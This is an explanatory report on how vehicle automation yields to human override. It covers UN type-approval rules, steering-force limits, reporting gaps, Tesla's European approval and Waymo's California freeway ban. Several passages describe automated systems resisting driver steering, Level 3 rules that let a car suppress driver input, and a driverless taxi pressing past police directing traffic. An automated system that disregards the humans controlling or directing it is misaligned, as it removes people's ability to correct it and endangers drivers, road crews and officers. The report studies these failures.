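A manufacturer can sell a car in the European Union despite a poor Euro NCAP grade, but not without type approval, which an authority grants after checking documents and test results. In the United States, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards. Type approval therefore lets an authority stop a car that resists its driver before anyone buys it. The main rule for Level 2 systems, UN Regulation 171, took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to yield to the driver and limits the force a driver may need to override the steering, but it sets no test procedure for either requirement.

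### Override and controllability

UNECE's definition of a driver override is much the same as the one given at the start. It covers only what the driver does, and separate clauses set out how the car must respond. The term was added late in the drafting process. UNECE lists an October 2023 proposal from Norway to add it.

Controllability measures the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs, whether the driver, the system or something outside the car caused the condition. The regulation sets no minimum probability, but it requires manufacturers to allow for the driver's reaction time so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment, including during a manoeuvre.

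A system can be easy to override and still move the car too quickly for the driver to correct it. Suppose lane centring steers towards the next lane by mistake, but stays within the regulation's limits for normal lane keeping. Those limits allow sideways acceleration to reach 3 metres per second squared and to build up at about 5 metres per second cubed. At these maximums, a car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line in about 1.0 second. If the manufacturer had limited the acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the car would take about 1.9 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react could keep the car in its lane with the lower limit but not with the higher one, however easily the wheel turned.

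The regulation suggests strategies such as limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane, and monitoring the driver.

### The override clauses

The car's duties depend on which control the driver uses.

| Driver's input | What must yield | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control | Stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
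| Brakes to keep the car at a standstill | Speed control | Not specified |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control | Resumes, up to the current maximum speed |
| Steers, with a force of at most 50 N | Steering assistance | Not specified |

The transmission appears in the definition of an override but has no clause of its own.

The system may stay active during an override if "priority is given to the driver input". This allows both suspension and shared control, but the regulation doesn't define priority. In the earlier pothole example, the system kept applying 1 Nm of torque while the driver steered, but it would probably comply because the driver could still decide where the car went. The regulation also sets no maximum delay, so a car could take a full second to give way to the driver without breaching a numerical limit.

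The UN rules only partly address clarity. The car must show whether the system is active or on standby, and its signals must be unambiguous. But if the system stays active throughout an override, as the rules allow, it may have no change to show.

The brake and accelerator clauses apply only to speed control, so steering assistance may continue when the driver presses either pedal. A European car that let its driver accelerate as the Katy car did would therefore have complied with the accelerator clause. However, the system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, so the manufacturer needs a strategy for withdrawing assistance safely if the driver accelerates past that speed. The regulation's example is to keep steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

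### Three kinds of requirement

Regulation 171 uses three phrases to indicate how strictly a requirement applies and how an authority can check it.

| Wording | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" | The system must always comply, including in every relevant test | A steering override takes no more than 50 N |
| "Shall aim to" | The system should generally comply, but circumstances may prevent it | The system avoids a collision it has detected, or makes it less severe |
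| "Shall be designed to" | Tests alone can't settle the matter, so the authority examines the design | The system's actions remain controllable |

A car that fails a "shall" requirement doesn't comply. If it fails one of the other two kinds of requirement, the manufacturer can still get approval by explaining the failure and showing that the system remains free from unreasonable risk.

The override clauses mostly use "shall", so an authority that measures 60 N at the steering wheel has found a clear violation. If it finds instead that drivers can't recover from a sudden swerve, the manufacturer may still be able to justify the design. This is reasonable, because no track test can cover every swerve and every driver. But it means the regulation is firmest on force and leaves the authority to judge whether a driver can prevent harm.

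### How an authority checks an override

Approval begins with an audit, in which the manufacturer describes the system's functions and control strategies, its input and output signals, and the ways to override it. The manufacturer may keep the more sensitive safety analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. The authority then tests a selection of the declared functions, following the manufacturer's test procedures unless the regulation specifies a procedure.

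The audit rules also call for tests in which a function is "overridden". Here the word means that one electronic system takes precedence over another, so a car could pass such a test without anyone touching the wheel.

The physical tests include driver override. The authority must assess it on a track or a public road, but agrees on the scenario with the manufacturer. Other tests are much more specific. In one, the car follows another vehicle, which changes lanes three seconds before it would hit a stationary car. The regulation fixes both vehicles' speeds, at 70 and 50 km/h, and the path of the lane change. A car passes a basic test of this kind if it succeeds in two runs, and it may repeat one failed run.

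These scripted tests can't also test override, because the driver must not make any steering corrections during them. That condition makes sense for finding out what the system does by itself, but it leaves each authority to decide how hard, how fast and in which direction a driver should pull the wheel in an override test. One authority might test a light pull at 50 km/h and another a hard pull at 130 km/h, and both could report that the car had passed.

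Unlike outside researchers, authorities may log any data channel that the system uses during the road test, or ask the manufacturer for the logs. They could therefore obtain the lane-centring system's torque request, which is usually missing from crash files and studies of everyday driving. With that signal and the driver's torque, an authority could measure delay and completeness on an ordinary test drive.

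### The 50-newton limit

The 50 N limit also appears in Regulation 79, the older UN rule on steering equipment. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces the version that took effect in October 2017. In that version, the limit applies to lane keeping and to corrective steering, which intervenes briefly, for example to stop a car from drifting out of its lane.

At the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, 50 N produces a torque of

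50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 Nm

This torque is nearly four times the 2.5 Nm at which Euro NCAP gives full marks for torque, and nearly twice the 5 Nm above which a car gets no points for its response. A car could therefore score nothing in Euro NCAP's steering test and still be well within the UN limit. Because that limit is a force, it permits more torque on a larger wheel, such as 10 Nm at a radius of 0.20 metres.

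A force of 50 N is about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Most drivers can manage it with both hands, but someone with weak wrists or only a few fingers on the wheel would struggle. Regulation 79 allows an ordinary car to require up to 150 N to turn into a tight circle at 10 km/h. This suggests its limits are meant to keep steering physically possible, whereas Euro NCAP wants to avoid discouraging drivers from steering.

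Unlike Regulation 171, Regulation 79 explains how to test the limit. For corrective steering, the driver lets the car start to leave its lane, waits for the system to intervene and then overcomes the correction. For lane keeping, the driver takes both hands off the wheel in a bend and then steers out of the lane. The tester records the driver's steering force in both cases.

The bend is gentle, though. Between 100 and 130 km/h, it must require a sideways acceleration of only 0.64 to 0.72 metres per second squared, which at 110 km/h means a radius of about 1.4 km. A manufacturer may design the system to steer more than four times as hard, up to 3 metres per second squared. It must show that the force needed to override it stays within the limit across the system's whole range, but it can do this with documents, so the physical test measures resistance only where the system has little steering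 to do.

This procedure would still be a useful addition to Regulation 171. That newer regulation covers systems that can change lanes, turn at junctions and drive around obstacles, but its override test is less specific than the one for basic lane keeping.

The limit on lane keeping followed a debate about how precise the rule should be. A 2016 draft required designers to suppress "excessive intervention of steering control" and gave excessive torque as an example, but it set no numerical limit. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, called for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). The version that took effect in 2017 kept the phrase about excessive intervention and added numerical limits on force, sideways acceleration and how quickly that acceleration builds up.

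Manufacturers asked for stricter wording because a vague rule lets each authority decide what force is excessive, and they can't design for that in advance. A figure also makes results comparable between countries. But a system that needs 45 N to override is now plainly legal, even if an examiner would have called that excessive. The manufacturers were right to want a threshold, but 50 N is too high to show that drivers can easily override lane centring.

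### Reports from cars in use

Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to monitor the system in customers' cars after approval and to notify the authority of serious crashes as soon as practical. A crash is serious if someone needs medical attention, or if an airbag or similar device goes off. The duty to notify applies only if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the US reporting order.

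A suspended system still counts as on, so the rule covers crashes during a brief override. But if steering switches the system off completely, the rule covers crashes for only five more seconds. Of the 55 inadvertent-override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, up to 12 would fall outside that period if the speed control had switched off too, and many of the others might not be serious enough to report.

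At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report:

- serious crashes that it knows about
- the number of cars with the system, and the distance they covered with it active and on standby
- how often the car had to respond to an unavailable driver
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of distance driven with a set speed above the speed limit.

The list doesn't include overrides, so a resisted override would be reported only if it led to something on the list, such as a serious crash or the car detecting a faulty torque sensor and switching the system off. The report would then record a crash or a failure, and the authority would have to investigate to learn that the car had resisted its driver. If the driver pulled harder and regained control, the report would not include the incident.

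The manufacturer and the authority can agree on additional information, and two figures would fill much of this gap. One is the number of steering overrides. The other is the number of those overrides in which the system was still opposing the driver with more than, say, 1 Nm half a second after the driver began to steer. Dividing the second by the first would give the rate of resisted overrides, which crash files can't provide.

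UNECE lists some efforts to improve the reports, including a July 2025 proposal by Germany and the UK to amend the reporting requirements, and later papers on data recorders for Level 2 systems. A recorder that stored both the driver's torque and the system's would also help crash investigators.

### When a car may resist

A Level 3 car is allowed to resist driver input more, because its driver may legally be doing something else. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which drives the car on motorways and similar roads until it prompts the driver to take over. Because a driver who is reading might knock the wheel with an elbow, steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration. The threshold must also vary with whether the driver appears attentive, and the manufacturer must justify it during approval.

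This threshold delays or blocks a weak input but lets a firm one through. Another clause goes further and allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If a driver wakes up and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, the car might not turn.

Regulation 157 also requires a Level 3 car to record when it reduces or suppresses a driver's input, which the rules sometimes permit. An investigator can use the record to find out that the car refused a command, but the time stamps are too coarse to measure a delay of a few tenths of a second. Regulation 171 does not require Level 2 cars to record resistance to the driver, even when the rules forbid that resistance.

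A separate UN regulation deals with drivers who press the accelerator instead of the brake, typically in car parks. It covers cars that are standing still, or nearly so, with an obstacle just in front. If the driver suddenly presses the accelerator hard, the car must limit its acceleration to prevent a collision or lower the impact speed. The rule would not have helped in Katy, where the car was already moving along a street.

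### Whether yielding should be absolute

The argument for making a car always yield to the driver is strongest at Level 2, because the driver is responsible for everything the car does and often intervenes when the system has misinterpreted the road. A system that could block inputs it classified as dangerous would be relying on the same sensors and software that the driver was trying to correct. For example, if it wrongly detected an obstacle in a clear lane, it might prevent the driver from steering into that lane.

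A system that always yields is also easier for drivers to learn and for examiners to test. A driver in an emergency has no time to consider whether the car will accept a command. An examiner can measure whether the system yields to a certain force, but would need many more tests to establish whether it refuses only the inputs it should.

However, people make mistakes with the controls, and some are fatal. A car that always yields to driver input will do so even when an elbow bumps the controls, a fainting driver's foot presses a pedal, or a panicked driver swerves into oncoming traffic. It will also yield to a driver who has just looked up from a book and doesn't yet understand the situation.

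The effect of suppressing drivers' inputs depends heavily on how often those inputs are dangerous. Suppose a system suppresses 90% of dangerous inputs and mistakenly suppresses 1% of sound ones. The table uses invented figures to show what would happen in 100,000 overrides.

| | Attentive drivers: 1 input in 1,000 is dangerous | Distracted drivers: 1 input in 10 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous inputs suppressed | 90 | 9,000 |
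| Sound inputs suppressed | 999 | 900 |
| Share of suppressed inputs that were sound | 92% | 9% |

The same detector is wrong in 92% of its refusals with attentive drivers but in only 9% with distracted ones. This difference is a reason to allow refusals at Level 3 and not at Level 2, provided that Level 2 drivers are paying attention. The error rates aren't enough to decide the question, though, because blocking one swerve into a lorry may prevent more harm than blocking ten lane changes causes.

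Pedal errors from a standstill are a reasonable exception to driver override at any level of automation. Drivers rarely have a good reason to accelerate hard towards a wall a metre away, and a mistaken refusal does little harm because the car is barely moving. At motorway speed, a mistaken refusal could be fatal. The best rule for Level 2 would therefore require the car to yield to every firm input while moving, with exceptions only where the detector's error rate is known and the car records each refusal.

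### Amendments and studies since 2025

The original Regulation 171 did not fully cover manoeuvres that the system starts without the driver's command or confirmation. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), a proposal that the UN's vehicle forum later adopted, added rules for them and allowed some systems not to ask the driver to hold the wheel.

Both changes make overriding more important. A driver who didn't order a lane change may have to work out why the car is moving before overriding it. A driver whose hands are off the wheel also needs time to reach it. At 110 km/h, an extra half-second means the car travels another 15 metres before the override begins. A test that started timing when the driver's torque reached the threshold would not measure any of this delay.

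According to UNECE, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented a summary of its tests of Level 2 cars in April 2025, followed in July by results on controllability and drivers' reactions. It makes sense to study controllability and reactions together because a driver who reacts slowly may recover from a mild error but not from an abrupt one. Such a study also needs to record steering torque to distinguish slow reactions from resistance at the wheel.

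A further amendment proposed in April 2026 would allow systems to withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. It would also clarify how to test software that doesn't follow fixed rules and may respond differently when a test is repeated. Two or three successful override tests are much weaker evidence if the next one could have a different result.

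A British proposal in May would require manufacturers to describe what the system does if the driver becomes disengaged during a manoeuvre. Two days later, a broader proposal to amend the original version of the regulation included the same requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' list of the paragraphs that proposal would change does not include the override clauses, so the 50 N limit and the undefined word "priority" would remain in that version.

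UN groups have also been drafting a global regulation for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). According to UNECE's list, in July 2025 the Commission asked the Level 2 drafting group which of the global regulation's audit rules to carry over. Borrowing these rules could strengthen the audit of Level 2 systems, but the two sets of regulations can't simply share override rules. A car without a driver's seat has no driver to yield to, so a global rule has to specify who may intervene and how.

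### Tesla's European approval

In the most prominent test of these rules so far, RDW checked more than 400 requirements before approving version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 on 10 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel when conditions allow, but they remain responsible and must be ready to take over at once.

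In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW reports doing more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

The explanation does not mention override tests. Regulation 171 requires a physical test of driver override, so RDW presumably did one, but it has not given figures for force, speed or delay. RDW says it can't always share details, because manufacturers supply commercially sensitive information. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

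Some secrecy about software and safety analysis is understandable, but it is much harder to justify for the force needed to turn a steering wheel, which any competitor could measure by buying the car. Euro NCAP's poor result for Autopilot may not apply to Full Self-Driving, which is a different system, but it gives buyers good reason to ask about the steering force.

RDW wrote in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but it averages only about 600 kilometres per car, and a case where the system resisted the driver's override but nobody was harmed would probably not count as an incident.

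The same fleet could provide strong evidence if Tesla reported overrides. If the system was on for the whole distance and drivers disengaged it as often as those in the MIT study, about once every 10 kilometres, there would have been about 2.4 million disengagements. If most were overrides and a proper search found no case of the system resisting, the failure rate would probably be well below one in 500,000. RDW has already increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so Tesla should be able to add a count of resisted overrides.

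Tesla has since reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change RDW approved in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The lower speed margin may lead more drivers to press the accelerator, which makes it more important that they understand what the pedal overrides and what it leaves on.

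The Dutch approval is provisional and does not automatically apply elsewhere. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) describes it as the start of an EU procedure for new technologies, and other countries can recognise it in the meantime. Italy cleared the system in November (Chen, 2026, *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*).

Approval across the EU requires a majority vote in a committee of member states. ETSC, a European road-safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) to allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

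Before voting, member states could ask RDW for the peak steering force in its override test, the car's speed, and the time the system took to give way. If RDW measured only the force, a technician with a torque sensor and access to the car's data could measure the rest in a day on a test track.

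## Driverless taxis in California

Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The override rules for Level 2 cars don't help much in judging these taxis, because those rules assume a driver who can reach the controls. A passenger, a remote worker, an emergency official on the road, or the state regulator can still intervene, mostly by sending a request or an order. The car yields if it drops its own plan and carries out the request or order. Of the five measures introduced earlier, delay, completeness, persistence and clarity also apply to requests and orders, but force matters only when someone climbs in and moves the car by hand.

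| Who intervenes | What should happen | Main public record |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger asks to stop | The car finds a safe place and pulls over | Passengers' own accounts |
| A remote worker gives advice | The car follows the advice if the way is clear | Almost none |
| Police or firefighters direct traffic or close an area | The car stops, waits or leaves | Videos, news reports, notices of traffic violations |
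| The regulator limits where the cars may drive | The company keeps its fleet within the limit | Official orders and company statements |

### Passengers and remote workers

A Waymo passenger can press a button on the screen or in the app to ask the car to pull over. The car should then look for a safe place to stop, so some delay is by design. On a freeway, the nearest safe place may be an exit a mile ahead, which takes nearly a minute to reach at 65 mph. A tester who timed only how long the car took to stop after the button press couldn't tell whether the system responded slowly or the exit was far away. The tester would also need a log of when the car changed its route. Waymo appears not to publish either time, so the remaining evidence is passengers' accounts.

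Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo taxi along Highway 101 in May 2026 when it drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and someone in it shouted "Stop Waymo". The taxi eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential area, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Slade posted that he had "felt utterly helpless" (SFist, 2026).

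ABC7 Los Angeles does not mention Slade asking the car to stop, so his ride is weak evidence about whether the taxi responds to the stop button. The Mountain View crash is weak evidence about how a car responds to steering for the same reason. Slade's ride is better evidence about how the taxi responds to police, because it kept going while an officer was shouting at it.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has acknowledged that passengers give up control and may find this more worrying at 65 mph, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. She presented this as a psychological effect that the company has to manage. Passengers also have a practical problem if they can't tell whether the car has registered a request, and the clarity measure covers that problem.

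California distinguishes remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, from remote assistants, who give advice or information and leave the driving to the car. Waymo's remote staff are assistants. For example, if a taxi stops at a row of cones and can't determine which lane is open, an assistant can look at the camera images and suggest one. The car should still check that the lane is clear before it moves, so rejecting the suggestion may be correct. Counting every rejection as a failure would therefore overstate the number of failures, and someone would have to review each case.

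California's new rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote workers, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles applies them to commercial services as well as test fleets. The standards cover workers' qualifications but don't require a company to report how quickly its cars act on the workers' advice, or how often the cars don't act on it.

### How the freeway ban came about

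Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first serious problem came on 18 May 2026, when its taxis drove into active construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Federal records list 13 such incidents, seven in the Bay Area and six in Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo suspended freeway service the next day and recalled the software in nearly 4,000 cars. It told NHTSA that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs".

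After software updates, the taxis began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix and later in California (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

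The next day, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars slow the traffic and hold it behind them. This is a routine way to clear debris from a freeway. A Waymo taxi reached the stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the taxi returned to the stopped lane. Potter gives this account in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, based on the video and the patrol's statement to NBC Bay Area.

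Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes the taxi as moving faster, "blasting past" two patrol cars in the fast lane and then trying to get around one that swerved. The speed matters because officers have time to react to a taxi creeping towards a gap, but may not if it is moving at freeway speed. The car's speed log would show which account is right, but neither Waymo nor the state has published one.

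The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. It bars the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The department found that the repeated incursions into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed to the order (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

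Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the company also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its taxis running on surface streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban.

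### What the November incidents say about yielding

At Burlingame, signs and cones marked the closure, and nobody is known to have given the taxis an order as they drove in. In the Delft researchers' terms, the cars failed at tracking, meaning that they did not respond to the road crew's reasons for closing the lanes. On Interstate 280, by contrast, officers were directing traffic in person, which is much closer to an override.

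The taxi stopped for the officers only after a patrol car had blocked its path. It would presumably have stopped for any vehicle parked there, so the stop is evidence that collision avoidance works but little evidence of whether the car responds to police authority. An officer who has to block the car with another vehicle is in a similar position to a driver who has to overpower a steering motor.

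The taxi may have failed to detect the patrol cars as police, as Barmann suspects when he asks whether the software needs flashing lights. It may have detected them but not interpreted their slow weaving as an instruction. Or it may have classified the scene correctly and still planned a route through the gap. These failures would look the same on video, but each needs a different repair. To find out which occurred, an investigator needs three timestamps from the car's log: when the officers began to hold traffic, when the software first labelled them as police directing traffic, and when it changed its plan.

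To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are designed for. The department hasn't said how much evidence is enough. By the formula used earlier for clean overrides, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. The closures would also have to differ from one another. Three taxis with the same software entering one closure count as closer to one failure than three, and 3,000 clean passes by the same closure would likewise count as far fewer than 3,000 successes.

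The ban is an intervention, and the best documented of the four kinds. It came six days after the Burlingame incident, covers every freeway in the state, and lasts until Waymo satisfies the regulator. Compliance is easy to check because anyone can see a driverless taxi on a freeway. But a regulator acts far more slowly than a driver and can prevent only later incursions. The summer's events also show that an error can recur when a system resumes after a correction. Waymo withdrew its taxis, updated them and sent them back, and some repeated the mistake. Similarly, lane centring can follow the same wrong marking again once the driver's hands relax.

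### Rules for emergencies

California had strengthened its rules for such encounters before the ban. The California DMV announced the new rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The main duties are:

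| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A first responder calls | Answer within 30 seconds |
| An official closes an area electronically | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| A first responder needs to move a car | Provide access to a manual override |
| Police see a traffic violation | Accept a notice of noncompliance |

The two time limits apply to the company rather than the car. The 30-second limit measures how quickly a person answers, so it resembles the takeover times that researchers collect for Level 3 drivers. The two-minute limit measures how quickly the company sends an order to its taxis. When the California DMV explained the final wording, it aligned this limit with a state law under which the manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A company could therefore send the order after 90 seconds and meet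 the deadline while one of its taxis was still in the area. At 25 mph, a taxi covers about 1.3 km in two minutes.

The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter or stay in a closed area, so the rule covers the cars' behaviour. But to judge how well a fleet complies, the state would need to know when each car changed course and when it left the area.

None of these channels clearly suits a traffic break. The blockade moves and may last only minutes. An officer weaving across several lanes can hardly call a company or draw a boundary on a map, so the car has to recognize the officer's signals itself. The DMV says local officials have the power to close an area, but the highway patrol is a state agency. Waymo had worked with the patrol on protocols before its cars began driving on freeways, but the patrol told NBC Bay Area that it had not been in contact with Waymo about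 the Interstate 280 incident, before or afterwards.

Firefighters often find a driverless car stopped in their way that won't move. The manual override is meant for this situation. As with ordinary cars, evaluators can measure how long a firefighter takes to gain control and whether the automation stays off afterwards. Companies must also report immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, welcomed extra details in these reports that would help show how immobilizations affect emergency crews, rail services and other road users.

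*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that police in San Bruno were unable to ticket a driverless car in September 2025. Officers can now create a dated record of a violation, but only if they choose to write a notice of noncompliance. Potter found no report of a citation for the Interstate 280 incident, although millions of people have watched the video.

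The DMV did not commit in its announcement to publishing reply times, the time taken to clear an area, or the share of orders that companies carried out, and no such figures appear to be public so far. The state may be collecting good evidence about compliance, but outsiders can't yet use it.

### Disengagement reports

California's older measure of human intervention is the disengagement of test cars, which companies with testing permits have had to report every year since 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detects a failure or when safe operation requires the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a driverless test car, the second condition is that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires the deactivation.

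California's definition is narrower than the MIT study's, which counted every time a driver switched Autopilot off. A Californian test driver who takes over to stop for lunch does not have to report it. The reporting requirement also excludes private roads, tests in other states, simulations and any system below Level 3, so Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is exempt.

The largest omission from the disengagement reports is commercial driving. Companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows them to run a public service. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The reports presumably exclude most of that driving.

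In the year to 30 November 2025, the latest period with figures, test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles on public roads, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The Assembly paper puts the driverless share at 4.192 million miles, which leaves about 5 million with a safety driver on board.

The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Each company decides for itself what "safe operation" means, and a cautious policy raises its count. Suppose one company tests for 100,000 miles in central San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. The drivers take over 200 times, and the company later judges that 20 of these takeovers were necessary for safety. A second company drives the same distance on quiet suburban roads and reports 10 takeovers. The first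 company looks twice as bad as the second if it reports 20 and twenty times as bad if it reports all 200, though its cars may be better.

Even a perfectly consistent count of disengagements would not measure how readily the automation yields to the driver. If one car's automation releases control as soon as the test driver brakes, and another's keeps accelerating for 0.8 seconds first, each car produces one disengagement with the driver as its cause. As in the MIT study, an override that the automation resisted throughout might leave no entry. The gap is more frustrating here because the companies built the systems and could log the driver's input and the car's response to the millisecond.

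The annual reports identified whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement. A 2024 bill, reproduced on LegiScan, would have written this reporting requirement into state law. But this information doesn't show how quickly the car responded to the intervention.

California has since replaced the disengagement report with reports of driving-system failures. The February announcement described the plan, and the state adopted the new rules in April. Under the revised draft described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, companies would report these failures monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for commercial services. According to a California DMV memo, the first reports are due for the first full calendar quarter after the rules take effect. If they took effect in April, that quarter ran from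 July to September 2026.

The change is useful because it brings commercial fleets into the system. But the DMV based the new category on SAE International's definition of a failure, which is a malfunction that stops the automation from driving reliably. If a taxi enters a construction closure while every component is working as designed, that might not count as a failure.

Another new measure, hard braking during tests, would also miss a car that drove smoothly through a row of cones. It counts an event only if the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and its speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The new reporting system may record fewer overrides than the old one, because a safety driver's takeover may no longer be recorded if the driving software made a mistake but did not malfunction.

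### Why a low crash rate leaves the question open

Waymo usually defends itself by citing its safety record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. These are large differences, and most people care most about crashes. But neither incident in November involved a reported collision, so both would make the crash rate look slightly better by adding miles without crashes.

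Orders from officials are also too rare to affect the average injury rate much. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, receives 200 orders from police or firefighters, and fails to follow 20 of them (invented figures). If one in a hundred of these failures leads to an injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 per million miles. That could easily go unnoticed among injuries from ordinary crashes, even though the cars failed to follow a tenth of the orders. The risk also falls on particular people, such as a road worker who relies on cones to keep cars away.

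A crash rate can fall while human control gets worse, for instance if a company improves how its cars drive in ordinary traffic but neglects how they respond to police. Conversely, a taxi that stopped the instant a passenger pressed a button would score perfectly on delay but would probably cause crashes on a freeway.

The safety record is still relevant to whether the ban is wise. If Waymo's advantage holds on freeways, where it has driven for only part of a year, then sending its passengers back to human drivers will cause some injuries that the taxis would have avoided. The DMV has to weigh those injuries against the danger to road crews. To do that, it needs to know not only the crash rate but also how many closures and official orders the taxis met, and in what share of those cases they stopped or turned away without a patrol car in front of them.
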